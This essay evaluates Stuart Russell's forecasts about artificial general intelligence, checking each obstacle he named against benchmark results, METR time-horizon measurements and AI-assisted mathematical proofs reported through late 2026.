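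Russell has in effect given up the eighty-year estimate, though he hasn't publicly withdrawn it, so it counts as overtaken. The two views would be compatible if he thought AGI would come either very soon or very late, with little chance in between. But he told Whitworth he hoped a crash would bring "a decade of respite", which is a short delay for someone who expects to wait until the end of the century. He also still expected AGI to arrive eventually. The 25 percent estimate is still open.

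He seems to have changed his mind about how fast the breakthroughs will come, but not about how many are missing. He spoke of at least half a dozen steps in 2019, five or ten breakthroughs in 2021, and several in both 2023 and 2026.

### Compared with other forecasters

Russell's doubts about the current approach were common among researchers. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 of them. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This doesn't show when they expected AGI, because someone who doubts scaling could still expect researchers to find the missing idea next year.

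Expectations for AGI were also at a low point in the months around Russell's bubble forecast. Voss reports that in January 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. By November both Kokotajlo's group and Hassabis had shifted to much earlier dates. Many better-known optimists were therefore as doubtful as Russell at the time, but most have since changed their minds. In June 2026 Russell was warning that humanity was losing control of AI, according to the German report *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026), but that claim is not about when AGI will arrive.

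Todd's scoring suggests that the doubters were wrong about the speed of progress. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 percent by September. Even the AI experts underestimated the pace, and before ChatGPT Russell's estimate was later than most of theirs. However, Todd scored predictions about the next year or two, such as revenue and test results. A forecaster could miss all of those and still be right about when machines will match people in every relevant dimension.

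## Have the obstacles he named held up?

Russell's eighty-year estimate depended on breakthroughs that nobody had made yet, so it can be no more reliable than his list of them. His 2019 book lists four, starting on page 78: language and common sense, cumulative learning of concepts and theories, discovering actions, and managing mental activity. He thought it wasn't obvious that anything else of great significance was missing. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, he gave the Senate a second list, of things LLMs couldn't do. By December 2026 machines had overcome most of these obstacles in text-based work with checkable answers, but had made much less progress on them in other work.

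### Language and common sense

Russell described reading as a chicken-and-egg problem, because a machine needs knowledge to understand text, but most knowledge comes from text. His example was NELL, a Carnegie Mellon project that collected beliefs from English web pages between 2010 and 2018. It gathered more than 120 million and had confidence in only 3 percent of them. The rest included the belief that Nepal is a country also known as the United States. Each false belief made NELL more likely to misread later pages.

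He also gave a school science question about whether gravel, sand, blacktop or grass would be the best surface for a roller-skate race. To answer it, a machine must work out that children will be wearing the skates and that the "surface" is what they will skate on. A much harder task was to read every document available at the end of 1973 and assess, with explanations, how the Watergate impeachment process against President Nixon would turn out.

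This obstacle counts as overcome for text. The best evidence is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test designed to expose LLMs' failures. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, developed from ones that at least one leading model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models still answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, and 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The Watergate task is still open, because the training data of today's LLMs includes Nixon's resignation. A fair trial would need a model trained only on text from before 1974, much like the 1911 test that Hassabis proposes for general relativity.

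Russell was less right about how machines would get there. He suggested that hand-coded knowledge and better ways of representing facts would help, and he wrote that human-level AI was not a matter of "more engineers, more data, and bigger computers". But ChatGPT was a transformer, a type of network that Google researchers had published in 2017, two years before his book, and its makers trained it on several hundred billion words. Using this existing method on a far larger scale therefore overcame much of his first obstacle.

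Solving language also helped with the other obstacles. Russell pointed out that words such as "copper" contain the results of centuries of discovery, and that people pass on many useful actions, such as applying for a visa, through language. A machine that learns language therefore gets many concepts and plans ready-made. Anyone who treated the breakthroughs he named as separate steps, each requiring a long wait, would have overestimated how far off general AI was.

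### A consistent picture of the world

In *Written Testimony*, the first breakthrough Russell said was still needed was a design that "necessarily leads to a consistent internal world model". He doubted that ChatGPT consulted such a model, because it had stated that an elephant is bigger than a cat and, right after, that neither is bigger than the other. His research group had found a similar weakness in Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human. An average player could beat them by playing in an unusual but legal style.

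Kelly and colleagues measured consistency directly by repeating their questions and asking close variants of them. When a model had to be right every time, the average for the top five fell to 85.8 percent. Occasional random errors could account for most of the drop, since a model that gets 3 percent of questions wrong at random will get four in a row right only about 89 percent of the time.

In October, the AI company Elorian published *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), which includes failures with pictures that carelessness can't explain. One question is whether two more white books would fit on a pictured shelf of law journals. They would, in the existing gaps, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash had three tries apiece and said every time that the books wouldn't fit. All three models also described the taut chains pulling a plough as slack. Elorian picked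 these examples to illustrate the failures, so they don't show how common such errors are, but three models repeating the same mistake suggests that their understanding of the scene is incomplete. In the Google test, too, extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text.

Russell had warned about this in 2021, telling Aventine that image recognition programs with 98 percent accuracy had often done just as well when researchers showed them only the border of the picture, with none of the object in it. His claim about world models is right so far. But "necessarily" is a strict standard, and a system could become reliable enough for most purposes without any guarantee of consistency.

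### Time to think

Russell told the senators that LLMs "cannot deliberate for an extended period before generating output" because they process their input through a fixed number of circuit layers. An LLM runs the text through every layer once to choose each word, however hard the question is.

Long addition shows the difficulty. An LLM normally writes a sum's leftmost digit first, but that digit can depend on carries from every column to its right, so the network has to work out all the carries in one pass. Russell reported that LLMs still got multi-digit sums wrong after seeing millions of examples and many hundreds of complete explanations.

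Reasoning models get round the limit by writing out intermediate steps. The model can add the columns from the right, one at a time, and read each result back before going on. Every word it writes becomes input for the next pass through the layers. If the network has L layers and the model writes n words of working, the longest chain of computation before the answer grows from L layers to about

(n + 1) × L

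A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 words of working runs through about a million layers in sequence, compared with 100 for an immediate answer. Russell was right that each word gets a fixed number of layers, and that is still true. But in the same sentence he mentioned the way around this limit, when he said that an LLM's only memory was the output it wrote into its context window, the text it can take in at once.

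By 2022, researchers knew that LLMs did better when asked to show their working. Developers later built reasoning models by training LLMs to do this. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards, strengthens the kinds of working that lead to correct answers.

Neither the claim about deliberation nor the one about addition still holds. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. It got the right final answer on 49. The researchers had first marked several of its answers wrong, but then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. A system that couldn't deliberate or do reliable arithmetic could not have scored this well. Small mistakes persist, and Humanity's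 First Exam still includes twelve questions on basic arithmetic.

The same training also brought much progress on the last obstacle on the 2019 list, managing mental activity. Russell contrasted AlphaGo with Lee Sedol, one of the Go champions it had beaten. AlphaGo performed millions or billions of units of computation for each move, all of the same kind. Lee probably performed no more than a few thousand, but of many kinds, such as dividing the board into smaller contests or ruling out whole classes of moves. Russell said nobody knew how to organise such varied thinking in a machine. Reasoning models now do it for problems in text, where they split up a question, test a guess and abandon an approach that isn't working. They learned this through training, without anyone designing a scheme for it, so Russell's claim has been overtaken.

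It is still unclear whether machines can think as efficiently as Lee did. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or roughly 440 years of full-time work for one person.

### Memory and long plans

Russell called the discovery of actions the most important step towards human-level AI. By his count a PhD takes about a trillion actions, including each finger movement used to type the application. Nobody plans at that level. People string together large actions such as "apply" or "write a chapter" and fill in the details later. Programs could already plan this way if someone gave them the hierarchy of actions, but they couldn't build the hierarchy themselves. He wanted a robot that starts out knowing only that it can send currents to its motors, and discovers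 that standing up is useful.

LLM agents, which use tools and carry out many steps on their own, have mostly avoided this problem because they learned what actions like "apply for a visa" involve from their training text. Russell also wanted machines to find actions that have no name in any human language. It is still unclear whether they can do that in general, or whether a robot can discover standing up for itself.

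In 2023 Russell said that an LLM had no memory beyond its context window, which for ChatGPT held about 3,000 words, so it was "unsuited for an extended existence" and had difficulty with complex plans. This no longer describes today's agents, which can save notes and code in files and return to them later. But a new employee also learns the job through practice, which is different from rereading notes.

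METR publishes the usual measure of how long AI agents can keep working. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on the tasks that the model completes half the time. This horizon has grown very fast. Cotra (2026) put the best model's horizon at about five hours in January 2026 and about twelve a few weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR published its next update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). By then, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

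If a PhD takes 10,000 working hours, it is 250 times as long as a 40-hour week. That is about eight doublings, which at the current pace would take until early 2029. The remaining distance looks short on METR's scale, but this calculation is not a reliable forecast, because the estimates for long tasks are very uncertain and the scale is uneven. Cotra gives a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours for the twelve-hour figure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

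The bigger problem is that a PhD is mostly work that no computer can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some tasks of that kind in METR's update. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

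Evidence from actual workplaces is also less impressive than the time horizons. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google reported from their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At METR's pace, a 33-fold gap would close in about five doublings, or eighteen months, but Naam found that OpenAI's real-work horizon was growing much more slowly.

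Google DeepMind also reported that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The figure doesn't distinguish a one-line instruction from a day of repairs, but it shows that people were still making many of the decisions about what to build.

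Russell's 2023 remark that LLMs have difficulty devising complex plans is therefore out of date for software and similar work. His larger claim, that AI needs a conceptual breakthrough to plan and manage its activity over long periods, is still open, because even a week, which is long for a chatbot, is much shorter than a career.

### Building on earlier knowledge

Russell's favourite example of cumulative learning was LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves, in September 2015. The waves came from two merging black holes and changed distances on Earth by about one part in 2.5 sextillion. Scientists could recognise them because general relativity predicted their shape, and that theory rested on centuries of earlier concepts such as mass and acceleration. Russell argued that no machine could get from raw data to such a discovery in one step. A machine would have to know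 which facts bear on a question and be able to invent concepts. As a small example of inventing a concept, he described a robot that watches backgammon and comes up with the idea of "doubles" to explain why some players move four pieces.

In 2019 he thought machines were "a very long way" from matching the scientific community, or even ordinary people, at this. Four years later he told the senators that there was "not even the beginning of an idea" how LLMs could manage something like LIGO.

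There has since been a beginning in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separately written programs had checked the logic. The post also looked forward to explanations of the proof's "new ideas".

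This is cumulative learning in Russell's sense, because the proof depends on a large body of earlier mathematics and adds to it. People still guided some of the work. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge saying he guided the approach until Claude far outpaced him "near the finish line". Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Alpöge's work with Tristan Buckmaster on the Navier–Stokes equations similarly drew on a programme that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started.

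In Russell's account, science also requires people to write down their findings so that others can use them. The Riemann proof is an odd case because, for now, machines can probably build on it more easily than mathematicians can. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked the proof independently and began a guide for human readers, with help from three AI tools. Two days after the release, the guide had reached 265 pages and still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove outright.

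Russell's remark "not even the beginning of an idea" is now out of date, but whether an AI could manage the whole of LIGO is still open. The physics calculations that Astra got right resemble one part of the project, working out what a known theory predicts. But people had chosen those problems and defined them well. LIGO's founders had to decide that the waves were worth looking for, then spend decades raising money and building detectors sensitive enough to find them.

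### Is scaling enough?

Russell told the Senate that further scaling "is unlikely by itself to lead to AGI", and he still thought so in February 2026. Most researchers in the AAAI survey agreed. Nobody has tested the claim cleanly, because the laboratories changed their methods while they were scaling up.

The available evidence mostly favours him. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, observed that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jumps. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures around when reasoning models appeared in 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. The same post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable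 share of computing budgets. The slowdown had not shown up by November 2026, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

Taken literally, the claim is right so far, but it is fairly hard to prove wrong. Because it includes the words "by itself", a success that involved any new technique would not disprove it, and Russell never said how big an idea has to be to count.

His supporters can argue that reasoning training and tools are the new ideas he called for. He told Aventine that a conceptual breakthrough is a core idea that "unlocks the next big phase in a technology", and reasoning training seems to have done that. He also told the Senate that the core ideas for the missing pieces had come largely from outside deep learning, which is true of the formal logic behind Lean. If so, he was right that new ideas were needed but misjudged how long they would take.

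Critics can reply that a reasoning model is the same kind of next-word network he doubted, with a modest addition. That addition, reinforcement learning, wasn't new. By Russell's own account, a draughts program shown on television in 1956 had used it to learn to beat its creator. If adding it was enough, progress depended more on persistence and money than on another insight like Szilard's. The first reading seems somewhat better supported, because growth sped up when the method changed, not when the models just got bigger. But the critics have the stronger case on language.

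A laboratory could help settle this by giving reasoning training and tools to a model no bigger than GPT-4 and comparing it with a far larger model that has neither. If the smaller model did much better on long tasks, the ideas would deserve most of the credit. If reasoning training helped only very large models, scale would deserve more of it.

Progress on work that computers can't grade will be another test. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration may not extend to such work, because reinforcement learning needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the time horizon for software grows from a week to a year while models still can't design a useful test or see that two books will fit on a shelf, that would be strong evidence that something is missing. If those abilities improve with more of the same training, the remaining breakthroughs Russell named may not be needed.

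AI research done by AI could make the distinction between more computing power and new ideas much less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's estimate of the mostly AI-driven speed-up at Anthropic ranges from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. But if AI systems do find the missing ideas, more computing power will have led to AGI by making the search possible, and Russell will still have been right that the ideas were necessary.
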